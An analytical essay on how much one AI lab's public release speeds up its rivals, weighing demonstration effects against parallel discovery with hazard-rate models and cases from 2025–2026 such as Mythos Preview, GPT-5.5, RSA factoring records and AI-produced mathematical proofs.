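# Demonstration Effects and Parallel Discovery in AI: How Much Does One Lab's Release Speed Up Its Rivals?

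## Two explanations for a rival's quick follow-up

In artificial intelligence, a demonstration effect is the change in a rival's timing that comes from learning that somebody has achieved something, apart from learning how they did it. A few companies, usually called labs, build the most capable AI systems, and when one shows a new ability, the others tend to match it within months. They may have copied it, or they may have been almost there already, in which case the first release changed little except who got the credit. Both explanations can fit the same dates, so it is hard to tell how much time a public demonstration saves a rival.

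A case from the spring of 2026 shows the difficulty. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software security flaws, and gave access only to about 40 organizations. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release comparable models in six to 18 months, Axios (2026) reported the next day. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, sixteen days after the Mythos announcement (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that no model had completed before Mythos. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

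Sixteen days is too short to copy a leading model from scratch. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. The April Axios report also cited a source familiar with OpenAI's plans, who said the company was already finalizing a similar model. Within a week of the announcement, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called Mythos "not a special model" and predicted that other companies would soon match it (Semafor, *Anthropic co-founder*, 2026). So OpenAI probably had most of the ability before April 7. Mythos could still have had a smaller effect, because news of it had leaked before the announcement, according to *AI #162* by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). OpenAI's leaders could have hurried their launch after hearing that news, and one anonymous source isn't enough to determine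 whether they did.

GPT-5.5 may not have matched Mythos Preview. One model succeeded in three of ten runs and the other in two, which is far too small a sample to tell them apart. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead, so by that measure OpenAI had not caught up in April.

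Quick follow-ups are nevertheless common. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. On one set of cybersecurity tasks, two recent open-weight models did about as well as closed models from four and five months earlier. In the institute's 2025 evaluations, the lag was six to ten months.

### Time saved

The alternative to a demonstration effect is parallel discovery, in which two or more groups reach the same result without learning of it from each other. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a case from the Second World War. An integral equation of a type he had helped to solve came up in his own work and in at least two unrelated military projects. Secrecy kept the projects apart, so each had to find the result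 for itself. Wiener put the delay at six months to a year, and probably considerably more.

Labs that never communicate may still reach the same result at about the same time because of a common cause that affects them all, such as a new chip, a published paper or a contest date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The contest date is enough to explain why both results came in the same month, without assuming that either lab influenced the other.

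To measure the demonstration effect, we need to know when a rival would have reached the result without the demonstration, and nobody can observe that counterfactual date. Time saved is the counterfactual date minus the actual one. Suppose a lab releases something in January, a rival matches it in June, and the rival would otherwise have matched it in August. The release gap, the time between the two public releases, is five months, but the time saved is only two. Under pure parallel discovery, the rival would have matched it in June anyway, so the time saved is zero. Time saved could even be negative if the demonstration discourages the rival. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reviews economic literature on research races that includes models in which firms watch each other's progress and the laggards become discouraged.

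*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of AI competition between a leading country and a follower, puts both explanations into one equation. With $F$ for the leader's capability and $F_B$ for the follower's, the follower advances at the speed

$$\dot{F}_B(t) = a_B\, e^{\gamma_B t}\, \frac{\phi(F_B(t))}{\phi(0)} + \delta\, \max(F(t) - F_B(t),\, 0).$$

The part before the plus sign is the follower's own research, which combines a starting rate $a_B$, growth in research capacity at the rate $\gamma_B$, and a factor $\phi$ that depends on how far the follower has already come. The rest is diffusion, meaning knowledge gained from the leader. Diffusion closes a fraction $\delta$ of the gap each month and stops if the follower pulls ahead. With a gap of 10 units and a $\delta$ of 0.1, for example, it adds one unit in a month. If $\delta$ is zero, the follower advances only through its own research.

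Outsiders see only a follower's total progress, so a follower with a strong research program and little diffusion can look nearly the same as a weak one that learns a great deal from the leader. The equation also can't isolate the effect of a demonstration, which happens on a particular day, because its diffusion term combines everything a follower might pick up and applies continuously, whether or not the leader has announced anything.

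### What it takes to build a matching model

How much a rival can gain from a demonstration depends on what it has already built. Developers make a large language model by training a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numerical connections, on huge amounts of text until it predicts text well. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, and scaling means improving models by increasing compute, data and model size. Pre-training, the first and most demanding stage, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company without chips or money gains little from hearing that a rival has succeeded.

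A company that already has a strong pre-trained model is much better placed to follow a rival's release quickly, since the later stages of training need less compute. One of these stages is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for outputs they want and penalize it for those they don't. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answers, and developers can use these checks to train a model to write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before it answers. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought.

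Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is a cheaper route. It needs a stronger model to learn from, so it can't directly improve the best systems. But it can speed up the spread of their abilities, even when their owners keep the parameters private.

### What rivals can learn from a release

At a minimum, a release shows rivals that something can be done. Wiener thought that the one secret of the atomic bomb worth keeping was that it could be built, and that the United States had revealed this without hesitation. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer, he wrote, is "already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer." The figure is rhetorical, and he offered no measurement to support it. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) similarly argue that the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, showed that the approach could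 scale, even though the company disclosed little about its methods.

A release can also reveal demand, as ChatGPT did for chatbots. Axios (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's revenue had tripled that year to $30 billion thanks to its popular coding tools, and that OpenAI was courting developers frustrated with Anthropic's recent stumbles. Competitors can infer the demand for coding tools from that revenue figure without a technical paper.

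Publishing a method gives rivals much more than the knowledge that one exists. In 2017 Google published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Arbel and Tokson recount that OpenAI, then a small lab, used the design to overtake Google.

Finally, rivals may get material they can use, whether code, downloadable parameters or a model's outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic is an interested party and uses the episode to argue for export controls, but if its account is right,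 a rival can react to new material within a day.

Only feasibility and demand belong to the demonstration effect in the strict sense. This distinction matters because a lab can announce a result while holding back method and material. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos Preview, publishing what the model could do but restricting access. *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which Anthropic describes the details of a research advance behind the gains as "research-sensitive". But even if a lab discloses nothing about its method, an engineer can guess at part of it from what the product does, how long it takes and what it costs.

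### Working, commitment and launch

There are at least three ways to date a rival's arrival at a technique. The working date is when its researchers had the technique running. The commitment date is when its leaders assigned staff and computing power to it in earnest. The launch date is when customers could use the result. These dates need not fall in that order, since some leaders commit after seeing a working prototype and others commit to a goal that nobody at the lab yet knows how to reach.

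Outsiders usually see only the launch. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models competing firms whose internal capabilities become observable, and start to earn profits and create risks, only after a deployment lag. The lag varies, and a lab may choose to lengthen it. Anthropic tested Mythos internally and with a small group before the April announcement. According to Graham, it never formally planned to make that version generally available.

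A demonstration can change one of these dates without changing the others. Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, working before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so ChatGPT could have changed when Google launched a chatbot but not when Google first had one. Arbel and Tokson's account of o1 is about the date of commitment. They say competitors saw that the approach worked and redirected effort toward it. If the anonymous source was right about GPT-5.5, Anthropic's announcement could have changed little except the launch date.

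Estimates of time saved are therefore easy to misread. If a rival already has a technique working and another lab's demonstration prompts it to launch four months earlier, the rival has hesitated for four months less but saved no research time. Those four months should count in estimates of how soon a product reaches the public, but not in estimates of when a capability first exists anywhere.

### What "without the demonstration" means

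If one lab releases in January and a rival matches it in June, the counterfactual date of the rival's release depends on which alternative history one has in mind.

If the lab had never released anything, the rival might have needed until the following March, so the time saved would be nine months. But rivals usually learn something even without a release, as the Mythos leak shows, and another lab may demonstrate the same result. If a third lab would have done so in April, the January release helped the rival only by letting it learn of the result in January instead of April.

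The estimate of time saved also shrinks if the lab itself would otherwise have waited until April. A rival that needs five months to respond would then have finished by September at the latest, and possibly sooner through its own work in the meantime, so the earlier release saved it at most three months. In general, releasing a result instead of postponing it can't save a rival more than the length of the postponement, provided the rival would have responded to the later news as fast as it did to the earlier.

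In June 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cybersecurity model to rival Mythos, with far less fanfare than Anthropic's models had received, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). The new version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of cybersecurity skill. After a quiet release like this, researchers at other labs still read the scores and learn what is feasible, but executives and investors may not notice, and without a wave of eager customers there is no new evidence of demand. The extra time that rivals save after a loud release, compared with a quiet one, is therefore mostly due to publicity.

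### The decision to publish

Whether a lab should publish an unreleased result depends partly on the size of this effect. If a demonstration saves rivals a year, announcing a dangerous capability brings forward the day when several companies have it, and the lab gives up much of its own lead. If it saves them two weeks, staying silent protects almost none of that lead and deprives everyone else of a warning. Graham defended going public about Mythos as a warning, telling Axios that the security industry needed to understand that such capabilities might come soon. The decision also depends on how rivals behave once they know. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* models competitors who learn each other's capabilities. Those who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close may cut corners on safety to win. In that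 model, openness makes disaster more likely only when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning.

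## What the gap between two releases can show

People who want to know how much labs speed each other up usually start with release dates, because these are public. A small probability model shows that the gap between two releases can, on its own, reveal little about how much time the first release saved the second lab.

### One gap, several explanations

Suppose a rival is working toward some result and, in every month that it hasn't yet succeeded, has the same chance of succeeding. That chance per unit of time is its hazard rate, $h$. A rival with a hazard rate of 2 a year needs half a year on average, and in general the average wait is $1/h$. Then another lab demonstrates the result, and from that day on the rival's hazard rate is $k$ times what it was. The average wait falls to $1/(kh)$, so the expected time saved is

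$$\frac{1}{h}-\frac{1}{kh}.$$

If the rival releases as soon as it succeeds, $1/(kh)$ is also the average release gap, which outsiders can observe. The expected time saved equals that gap multiplied by $k-1$. But the gap doesn't reveal $k$, as four imaginary rivals with the same average gap show:

| Hazard rate without the demonstration (per year) | Multiplier $k$ | Average wait without it | Average gap with it | Time saved |
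|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 months | 6 months | −3 months |
| 2 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | none |
| 1 | 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 4 | 24 months | 6 months | 18 months |

A six-month gap can come from a strong rival that ignored the news and so saved no time. It can also come from a weak rival that quadrupled its speed because of the news, which saved it a year and a half.

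In practice, even the average is hard to estimate, because a lab matches a particular breakthrough only once and waits with a constant hazard rate vary widely. A single gap of six months is consistent, at the 90% confidence level, with any average from two months to nearly ten years. Data from many releases would narrow that range, if the releases are similar enough to pool, but would not determine $k$.

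### Independent labs also finish close together

People who remark on a quick follow-up have usually measured the gap between the first lab's release and the next rival's. That rival is the fastest of several, so the gap is short even if no lab influenced another.

Suppose $N$ equal labs work independently, each with hazard rate $h$. When one of them finishes, $N-1$ are still working. Their combined hazard rate is $(N-1)h$, so the expected gap between the first lab and the second is

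$$\frac{1}{(N-1)h}.$$

If four labs each need two years on average, $h$ is 0.5 a year and the expected gap is 8 months. With seven such labs, it is 4 months. Gaps will therefore shorten as a field gains competitors, even if the labs pay no attention to each other.

The four independent labs finish, on average, 6, 14, 26 and 50 months after the race begins. If the first success quadruples the hazard rate of the other three, the averages become 6, 8, 11 and 17 months. The second lab then finishes 6 months sooner, but the three followers finish 18 months sooner on average. The 6-month figure is more useful for judging how soon a dangerous capability spreads beyond one company, and the 18-month figure for judging how much the leader's announcement helped a follower.

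An observer who knew when the race began could in principle estimate $k$ from such dates. Among the independent labs, the first success takes 6 months and the next follows 8 months later, whereas with the demonstration effect the next follows after 2. But labs rarely announce that they have started working on something, and a common cause can produce the same pattern. If a new chip quadruples every lab's hazard rate shortly before the first release, the others will also follow in quick succession, even if they learn nothing from that release.

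The constant hazard rate is a strong assumption because it implies that a lab with two years of work behind it is no closer to success than one that started today. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, criticizes earlier models of research races for this assumption, which makes firms' accumulated knowledge irrelevant to how they behave during the race. AI labs clearly accumulate things that help them, including data, code and the results of failed experiments.

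Adding memory to the model shortens the expected gaps between independent labs further. Suppose each of the four labs must complete four stages that take six months each on average. Each lab still takes two years on average, but the finishing times are less spread out, so the expected gap between first and second drops from 8 months to about 6.4. Memory also limits how much time a demonstration can save a rival that is nearly finished. If a demonstration quadruples a rival's speed, the rival saves an average of 18 months with all four stages left, but only four and a half with one stage left. The memoryless model can badly overstate the time saved by a close competitor because it assumes every unfinished rival has an average of two years to go.

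### Why news must change effort to save time

If a rival learns only that an approach works, and not how, the approach doesn't get any easier, so the multiplier $k$ has to come from something the rival does differently.

A lab can use its chips either to scale up a method it trusts or to test a new one. This resembles what economists often call a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine, in which one arm pays a known amount and the other may never pay. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyzes a game in which several players face this choice and can learn from each other's attempts. If the risky arm is good, its payoffs arrive after exponentially distributed random times, which means the hazard rate is constant. This holds only while the resources devoted to the risky arms stay the same, a condition that *Strategic experimentation with Poisson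 bandits* (2010) makes explicit when it describes the earlier model.

Let $e$ be the effort that a rival puts into the approach and $\lambda$ the hazard rate that each unit of effort buys, provided that the approach works at all. The rival's hazard rate is then $\lambda e$. News that somebody else has succeeded can change what the rival believes, but $\lambda$ is a fact about the problem and stays where it was. If effort goes from $e_0$ before the news to $e_1$ after it,

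$$k = \frac{\lambda e_1}{\lambda e_0} = \frac{e_1}{e_0}.$$

A lab that raises the share of its computing power spent on the approach from 10% to 40% has a $k$ of 4, while a lab that was already doing all it could has a $k$ of 1, even if the announcement surprises its researchers. The figure of 4 is generous, since four times the staff and chips seldom produce results four times as fast. If the hazard rate grows only with the square root of effort, the same reallocation gives a $k$ of 2, and a rival that would have needed 24 months saves 12 months instead of 18.

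A demonstration can raise a lab's effort if doubt had been holding it back. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models firms that are unsure how easy an innovation is. As time passes without success, the firms become more pessimistic, cut their research spending and may leave the race. Suppose a lab starts out giving an approach even odds of working and expects to need a year if it does. After two years without success, it should put the odds at about 12%, even if the approach is sound and the lab has just been unlucky. A demonstration at that point could save the lab years if it would otherwise have quit, but no time if it would have kept going at full strength despite its doubts.

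Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, applies this reasoning to a rival's success at an intermediate stage of a race. That success can signal that the project is easier than the other firm thought, or in Choi's words, "If you can do that, why not me?" Earlier models left out this encouraging effect because they assumed firms already knew the hazard rate.

If a demonstration sped up a rival's research, the rival should therefore have shifted staff and compute toward the demonstrated approach. If its allocation stayed the same, the news probably didn't save it much research time, though it may have launched a finished product sooner.

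A count of people and chips would miss a shift of effort within a project. A mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true may split the week between trying to prove it and searching for a counterexample. On hearing that somebody has a proof, the mathematician can drop the search and spend the whole week on proving it. Similarly, an AI team that has been dividing its experiments among five approaches can concentrate on the one that worked, if the release reveals which one that was. The team's budget and headcount may not change.

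### Waiting and giving up

Rivals' expectations complicate the comparison. In the model by Keller and colleagues, players experiment less than would be efficient because they free-ride, each hoping another will find out whether the risky option is worthwhile. A lab that expects its competitors to publish or launch what they discover has the same reason to hold back. When a demonstration comes, the lab's effort jumps partly because it had been waiting for one.

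Secrecy may delay a rival by much less than its behavior under openness suggests, because a rival that expects to learn nothing from others might work harder from the start. Suppose a rival that expects to learn from others has a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, for an average wait of 24 months, and a demonstration raises the rate to 2, for an average wait of 6 months. The demonstration saves it 18 months compared with its earlier pace. But if the rival had known that nobody would ever reveal anything, it might have worked at a rate of 1 a year, for an average wait of 12 months, and the demonstration would have saved it only 6.

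*Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* discusses an "encouragement effect" that works in the opposite direction. A pioneer may experiment more because success will bring the other players back to the risky arm, where their further attempts help the pioneer. This fits academic research, in which groups build on each other's papers, better than it fits companies that hide their methods. But a company that publishes a tool and hopes outsiders will improve it is relying on much the same effect.

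A demonstration can also discourage rivals. In Choi's model, a rival's progress encourages a firm but also means the rival is more likely to win, and this second effect is always negative. The firm's response depends on which effect is larger. If discouragement is larger, $k$ falls below 1, as in the first row of the table above. Choi also offers the model as a possible explanation for why firms shelve innovations. A firm that expects its progress to encourage competitors has a reason to withhold it.

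How much falling behind discourages a competitor probably depends on what second place is worth. In a patent race it may be worth nothing. Pure mathematics is closer to a patent race than commercial AI is, because most of the credit for a theorem goes to whoever proves it first. Commercial AI gives laggards a better reason to continue, because a company that launches the second-best chatbot can still win hundreds of millions of users. Doraszelski finds that when firms accumulate knowledge, the firm that is behind will try to catch up under some conditions, in marked contrast to earlier results.

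### The minimum build time

Release dates can at least show that a rival was already working on a result before another lab demonstrated it. Let the minimum build time, $m$, be the shortest time in which a rival starting from nothing could produce a matching result. If the rival matches the demonstration after a gap $g$ that is shorter than $m$, it must have begun at least $m-g$ before the demonstration. For example, if a result takes at least six months to build and a rival matches it within two, the rival started at least four months before the demonstration.

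Even if a rival had already started, the news may have sped it up a great deal. A rival with two months of work left at full strength, but working at a sixth of that pace, would have needed another year without the news. If the news brings it to full strength, it finishes ten months sooner, even though the two-month gap is far too short for it to have started from scratch. If the gap is longer than the minimum build time, the test is inconclusive, since the rival could have begun before or after the news. The gap also has to be measured from when the news first reaches the rival, which may be weeks before the official announcement if somebody has leaked it.

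The test works best for things that are slow to build, such as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI must have begun before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It works less well for mathematics done with AI, where a result can now be produced very quickly.

The gap between two releases can be very short. In October 2026, Anthropic and others published refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic problems take exponentially long to solve. Less than 24 hours later, Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, had used the counting technique behind the refutations to prove that a method without random choices can split a whole number $N$ into its prime factors in a number of steps that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of $N$. The best earlier guarantee for such a method grew roughly as the fifth root of $N$. The proof is about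 35,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Rousseau had much more to work from than the news that someone had succeeded. The refutations were public, and although nobody had yet explained them in readable form, their Lean proofs contained the whole method. So a day is roughly the minimum time a rival needs to extend a method it already has. A mathematician who heard only that the hypothesis was false would have had to find the counting technique first, and we can't tell from this episode how long that would have taken. The episode does show that two long proofs published in the same week may not have independent origins, though until recently it made sense to assume they did.

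### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

OpenAI announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad on July 19, 2025, and Google DeepMind announced its own on July 21. Nobody can build a model of that kind in two days, and the contest was already over, so OpenAI's announcement could not have improved Google DeepMind's answers. It could at most have changed the day on which Google DeepMind announced its score.

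We can learn almost nothing from the two-day gap about how far apart the labs were. The Olympiad takes place once a year, with new problems, so a lab whose model becomes good enough in November has to wait until July to show it there. If each lab reached gold-medal ability at a random time in the twelve months before the contest, they would get there four months apart on average but still announce in the same week.

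The near-tie also does not show that the two programs developed independently. Google DeepMind had announced a silver-medal score at the 2024 contest, which publicly demonstrated that gold was within reach. If OpenAI responded by putting more people or computing power into mathematics, the demonstration effect happened in the year before the 2025 contest, and the July 2025 dates would not reflect it.

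### Two factoring records in 16 days

The Olympiad had a fixed date. The factoring records of September 2026 did not, which makes them a better place to look for influence.

RSA is a widely used encryption scheme whose security depends on how hard it is to recover two large prime numbers from their product. In 1991 the company of the same name published a list of such products as a challenge. A team factored the 250-digit RSA-250 in 2020, and it remained the largest of these numbers to be factored until September 3, 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI startup Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis then broke the record by factoring the 896-bit RSA-896, using Claude and idle GPUs, the chips on which AI models run. Weis confirms the date of September 19 in *RSA-896*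 (2026).

A model with a constant hazard rate and no influence fits these dates poorly. If records fell at random about once every six years, the chance of another within 16 days would be less than 1%. Something must have raised the rate, and the obvious candidates are Lu's announcement and a common cause that had already raised the rate for everyone.

The two records have a common cause, which is that AI coding agents could help adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs. Neither record needed a new algorithm. According to kjfriedo's report on the Czech technology site Root.cz, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu used the best established algorithm and heavily optimized open-source software. Cognition's AI coding agents, called Devin, helped to move the heavy parts of the calculation onto GPUs and tune them. Eisele (2026) writes in *Can AI Crack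 RSA Encryption?* that Weis likewise used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs. By September 2026, then, anyone with a capable coding agent and access to many GPUs could have tried this, whether or not somebody else had just succeeded.

However, the starting dates don't rule out influence. Lu's main computation took about two weeks, so it must have begun around August 20. According to Eisele, the work on RSA-896 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. If those ten days ended on September 19, they began around September 9, six days after Lu's success. The 16-day gap is longer than the ten days of work, so the minimum-build-time test can't establish that Weis had started before the news.

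Starting on September 3 would have left Weis only six days to decide on the project and prepare the software, if the ten days cover only the calculation. That is conceivable with Claude writing the code. If the preparation took longer, the project must have begun before September 3. Weis's page gives neither a starting date nor a duration, so the question stays open until he publishes one.

Weis can't have learned much about the method from Lu's announcement, at least at first. On September 4, Hall reported in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Lu had offered very few details beyond a claim, perhaps in jest, to have used pencil and paper. Another Cognition engineer had suggested that the work took seven months and that Lu did it "by hand", without AI. Lu's technical account, which described two weeks of main computation and the use of Devin agents, appeared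 only on September 9. Weis's ten days began on about the same day, which may or may not be a coincidence.

Experts knew before any demonstration that RSA-260 could be factored. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, told Hall that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation and was "certainly feasible". The surprise in Lu's account was the low cost. The calculation used about 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu valued at around $414,000, and he estimated that its most expensive step cost about a tenth of what it would with the public state of the art. At that cost, somebody with idle GPUs at work could consider spending a spare week on what had been a project for a large team. Weis's 30 GPU-years come to about 11,000 GPU-days, or roughly 1,100 GPUs running continuously for ten days. Very few people could respond to the news on that scale, and one of those who could worked at an AI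 lab.

A demonstration effect on the research itself is more plausible in this case than in the other near-ties discussed here. A single person could shift effort within days, the necessary hardware was idle, and the dates leave just enough time. But without a record of when Weis first opened the factoring software, the effect remains only a possibility.

### The proofs of November 2026

In November 2026, AI labs announced solutions to famous mathematical problems within days of each other. On November 20, Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). On November 24, OpenAI posted solutions to two central problems in optimization (Sophie Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). The next day,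 Google published six papers by an AI system called Cogentic, including one on factoring, according to *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026).

The labs solved different problems, but they matched one another's more general ability to settle questions that had stumped mathematicians for decades. The minimum build time for that ability includes the months needed to develop a strong enough model, and then the time needed to find a particular proof, which may be only days or less.

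OpenAI plainly had a strong model long before November 20. In early August, it announced that an internal version of its next major model had made advances on ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade (Willison, 2026). OpenAI said each advance had cost less than $2,000 at the list prices of an existing model, though Willison pointed out that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without success. Even so, OpenAI had been announcing AI solutions to open problems for months, so it didn't need Anthropic's November announcement to learn that they were possible.

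Anthropic's work also had a long history. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), which Anthropic published on August 10, describes how a staff member asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but an unreleased research version improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of the relevant zeros of the zeta function that satisfy the hypothesis. The successful proof came in November, more than three months later. Competitors could read in August that Anthropic was making some headway on the problem, so the proof can't have been their first hint.

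It is far more likely that OpenAI had finished or nearly finished its optimization research by November 20 than that it started afterward and finished by November 24. Four days could have been enough, since Rousseau's proof took less than one. But Rousseau was extending a public method to a closely related question, and a proof about prime numbers gives someone working on optimization no similar head start. OpenAI also already had the model and the motive to do the work. Any effect of Anthropic's news was therefore probably on the date of OpenAI's announcement. A lab with a finished result may well announce it sooner when a competitor is getting all the attention, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI did so.

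The near-tie could also have been chance. Suppose two labs each announce a major mathematical result about once a month, at random times. After any given announcement by one lab, the chance that the other announces a result within four days is about 12%. Over half a year, the chance of at least one such pair is 55%. A similar pair had appeared in the summer. Willison noted that OpenAI's ten advances came a few days after Anthropic reported using Mythos Preview to find cryptographic weaknesses. With labs announcing results this often, close pairs will keep appearing, and people will notice them and forget the announcements that came alone.

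A dispute from earlier that autumn shows that interactions between labs can be much more complicated than a sequence of releases. It concerns whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. *anaguma's Shortform* (anaguma, 2024), a LessWrong forum thread that has run since 2024, relays the account of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Buckmaster had worked on the problem for a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and the two had released computer-checked proofs for related problems. Then, Buckmaster says, OpenAI researchers told him that one of their internal models had produced a proof of such a breakdown.

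From the dates alone, this looks like parallel discovery. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working for a year before they heard OpenAI's news, so it can't have prompted them to begin. Influence in the other direction is harder to exclude. OpenAI could have seen from the proofs they had already released that the problem was becoming tractable. They had also put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which they were using alongside Claude. Buckmaster was concerned that OpenAI might have trained its model on those sessions, and he asked the company's researchers about it. His concern isn't evidence that this happened, but if it did, OpenAI would have gained material from a competitor's unfinished work, with no announcement from which to measure a gap.

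## How often discoveries are made independently

The dates in a single case rarely show whether one lab influenced another or both made the discovery independently, so it helps to know how often independent discovery happens. If rivals would usually make the same discovery on their own within months, the first announcement saves them little time. A quick follow-up is stronger evidence of influence when independent discovery is rare.

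Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at roughly the same time. They argued that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist, and does not depend on any particular person. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called such cases "multiples". He thought a discovery becomes almost inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He noted that Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein had each reached this idea independently.

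In his 1961 paper *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, Merton claimed that even a discovery with only one discoverer is in principle a multiple, meaning one that several people would make independently, because the first announcement stops everyone else who was working toward it. A chemist who reads that another laboratory has made a compound will normally drop the project, and no historian will list that chemist as a co-discoverer. If Merton was right, the historical record badly understates how close the rivals were. But his claim is hard to test by counting discoverers, because it is consistent with any number of them.

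Lists of famous cases don't show how often independent discovery happens either. Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office with the telephone by a few hours in 1876, and Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880, according to a Brian Potter essay quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025). Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that such examples prove only that independent discovery is possible, because nobody who collected them also counted the discoveries made only once. The largest list, by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, has 1,434 discoveries made independently more than once between 1350 and 1990, and took a decade of manual searching, according to *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025). That is about two a year for all of science and technology, and another decade of searching would presumably have found more.

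### Counts that include the discoveries without a twin

In the survey for the sociologist Warren Hagstrom's *Competition in Science* (1974), most scientists said that somebody else had published a discovery of theirs first at least once. According to Clancy, 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology answered in the spring of 1966, and 63% reported that this had happened to them. Only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If they were halfway through those projects on average, the chance over a whole project was about 2.5%. The two figures are compatible, since a scientist with that chance on each project would have a 63% chance of it happening at least once in about 40 projects. However, the respondents judged for themselves what counted as the same discovery, and they may have seen more similarity between a rival's paper and their own work than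 others would have.

Structural biology, in which teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, allows a much more careful count. Journals require authors to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until about the time the paper appears, usually two to six months later. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses these records to find races, where a second team had uploaded the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public. The second team therefore can't have copied the published structure. Of 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017, 5% were in such a race, and a finished project had a 2.9% chance of losing one before publication.

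In one of these races, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University worked on the same enzyme complex. Leiden collected its data in February 2012, seven months before Irvine. But Irvine uploaded its structure in March 2013, a week before Leiden, and published it two months before Leiden. A historian who had only the publication dates would think that Irvine had been ahead all along.

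The 2.9% includes only losing teams that had already uploaded a structure when a rival published. Hill and Stein also looked for teams that had collected their data but not yet uploaded a structure by then. Among projects with the necessary dates, they found 1,778 such teams, compared with 979 that had already uploaded, so including them nearly triples the number of losers. Even the larger count leaves out every team that heard the news and gave up before uploading anything, and Merton's claim is about those teams.

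Teams that were unfinished when a rival published, but carried on, took 1.4 years longer to get from collecting their data to releasing a structure than teams that had already uploaded theirs. They were more likely to base their structure on an existing one, which makes the work easier, but they also added further structures and more analysis of what the protein does. The rival's paper helped them with the science but also gave them a reason to do more before publishing. Part of the 1.4 years is probably selection, since slow teams were more likely to be unfinished when the news came. Still, a demonstration can evidently lengthen a follower's project where simply repeating the winner's result earns little credit.

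Other counts vary by a factor of more than a hundred, mostly because they define duplicates differently. Clancy reviews several of them. Painter and colleagues studied 3,488 technical terms that entered evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011 and stayed in use. For 5.6% of these terms, more than one paper introduced the term in the same year. Clancy would reduce this to 2–3% because the same author may have written more than one of the papers.

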